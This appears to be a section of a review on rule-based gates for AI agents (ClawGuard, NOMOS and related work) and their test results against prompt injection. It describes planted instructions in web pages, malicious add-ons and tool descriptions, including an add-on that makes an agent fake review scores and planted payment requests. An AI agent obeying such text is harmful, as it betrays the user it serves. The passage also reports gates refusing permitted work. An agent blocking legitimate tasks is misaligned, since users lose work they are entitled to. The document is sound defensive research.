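The people with rules had mostly postponed the decision by choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Only 16 rules were "never", so few people had set a firm limit. When the assistant asked about actions they hadn't requested, they approved two-thirds of them. Some of these approvals may have been sensible, since one of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight.

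### Deriving the rules from one task

A model can write narrower rules than a tired user if it writes them before reading anything an attacker might have planted. *ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the model uses the user's request to draft rules for the files, network addresses and commands that the task needs. The user reviews and can edit the draft before the agent calls any tool. The operator's fixed rules, such as a ban on reading stored passwords, take precedence.

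ClawGuard uses a model to draft rules based on the user's request. If the user asks for a summary of some blog posts, the rules might allow the agent to fetch that blog and write to the reports folder, but not to run any shell commands. ClawGuard checks every later call against these rules and asks the user about anything they don't cover. Software also removes recognisable secrets from calls, and the same model inspects add-ons before the agent first uses them.

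Zhao and colleagues tested five models. On three sets of attacks hidden in web pages and documents, the models resisted at least 92.78% of attacks without ClawGuard and at least 99% with it. ClawGuard made more difference when the attacks came from tools or add-ons. The share of attacks that failed rose from 56.67% to 86.67% on SkillInject, a set of malicious add-ons, and from 62.10% to 89.50% on MCPTox, a set of malicious tool descriptions. The rules don't account for all of the gain on SkillInject, because the inspection of add-ons also helped.

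Many of the attacks that still worked on SkillInject did not require a forbidden call. One add-on told the agent to skip reviewing certain websites and give them high scores, so the agent used permitted tools to produce a false result. Weaker models also wrote less precise rules, sometimes treating an attacker's action as part of the task.

The rules could also be too narrow. When ClawGuard refused every call that needed approval, the agents kept 87.4% of their usual success on harmless tasks. With up to three approvals per task, they kept 95.1%. Success fell most on web tasks, because an agent often can't tell in advance which pages it will need. In the attack tests, software refused every request for approval, so the results don't show how well a hurried user would spot a bad rule or a bad call.

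### Compiling a written policy

A company may already have a written policy with rules such as "basic economy flights cannot be modified". *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) turns such a policy into a gate. Its compiler divides the policy into clauses, and a language model proposes a rule for each. The model makes five attempts and can use only conditions that a person has prepared, such as "the user has confirmed this action". Ordinary code then repairs or rejects faulty rules, and a majority vote among the attempts decides which of the remaining rules to keep. The finished gate runs without a model and uses only tool results and the user's own messages as evidence.

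Many of the proposed rules could not have worked. The code repaired or rejected 37% of the 79 rules proposed for an airline's policy and 13% of the 53 proposed for a shop's. One rule, drawn from a clause about authenticating customers before doing anything else, blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two that perform the authentication. In a separate test without the checks, eight of 14 airline rules and three of five shop rules would have been useless.

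Yu and colleagues tested the gates on a benchmark of customer-service tasks. They counted violations with separate, hand-written rules, because a gate judged by its own rules would look perfect. Among calls that changed something, the share that broke a rule fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop. Part of the drop depends on a strict reading of the policy. If one confirmation from the customer can cover several announced changes, the starting figures are only 36.8% and 13.6%.

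The gates blocked some permitted actions and allowed some forbidden ones. The rule about basic economy flights refused some cabin upgrades that the policy permits. In the shop, 21 of the 40 remaining violations involved two clauses for which the compiler had produced no rule.

Yu and colleagues also ran NOMOS on AgentDojo, the benchmark of planted instructions. AgentDojo has no written policies, so they wrote their own, already knowing the benchmark's attacks.

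| Kind of task | Attacks that succeeded, no gate | With gate | Harmless tasks completed, no gate | With gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% | 0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Slack messages | 70.5% | 0% | 90.5% | 14.3% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 3.6% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Office work | 7.3% | 0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |

The gate made the agent almost useless for Slack because it blocks actions on any person, channel or link that the user hasn't named, and many Slack tasks require the agent to find these in messages. In banking, the gate stopped every payment to the attacker. But in eight of 288 attack tests, the agent made a payment requested in the planted text to someone the user had paid before, which the policy permitted.

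The banking tests also show that a single request may not contain enough information to write a good rule. Yu and colleagues ran Progent, a system in which a model writes a policy for each task, on the same tasks, and 5.6% of attacks succeeded. Twelve of the 16 successes came from two tasks in which the user asked to pay a bill but didn't name the recipient's account. Whoever writes the rule can't determine the right account from such a request. The NOMOS policy allowed payments only to payees whom the user had named or paid before, which stopped the attacks. In one of the two tasks, it also stopped the user from paying the real bill, because the correct account number appeared only in the bill.

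### Who checks a policy that a model wrote?

A rule can be valid code and still mean the wrong thing. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) tested a model that wrote each policy in one attempt. Of the policies that should have denied something, 62.5% had the wrong meaning. In one typical error, the model changed "the assigned nurse" to anyone with the role of nurse, which would open a patient's record to the whole nursing staff.

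Software can partly check whether the list is correct. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) uses one component to write policies in a formal language called Cedar and another to criticise them. According to Yu and colleagues, the critic uses Cedar's analyser to find rules that conflict or have no effect. In *ActGov* (2026), a model may only propose policies, and a mathematical solver must show that they preserve certain security properties before anyone deploys them. A person still has to choose the right properties.

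No such tool can confirm that the rules match what the company meant. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) proposes testing whether the policy in ordinary language and its formal version lead to the same decision in every situation, but notes that nobody can check this directly because ordinary language is ambiguous.

A second model doesn't judge calls reliably either. Yu and colleagues had one review a sample of the calls that their hand-written rules had classified. Its verdicts differed from the rules' on 77 calls, and in 30 of these the model had the facts wrong, according to the records. The rules had missed three violations. Most of the other differences were over what counts as a customer's confirmation, which only the policy's owner can settle.

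The owner doesn't have to read code to do that. NOMOS can replay a new rule over recordings of an agent's past work and list the calls the rule would have refused. A telecoms policy told staff to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, and the compiler produced a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue. The rule passed all the structural checks, but in the replay it refused 47 of 49 payment requests from conversations that had ended correctly, which anyone who knew the business would recognise as a mistake. But a replay can test only what the recordings contain. It couldn't test an airline rule about sending compensation certificates, because no successful conversation on record included one.
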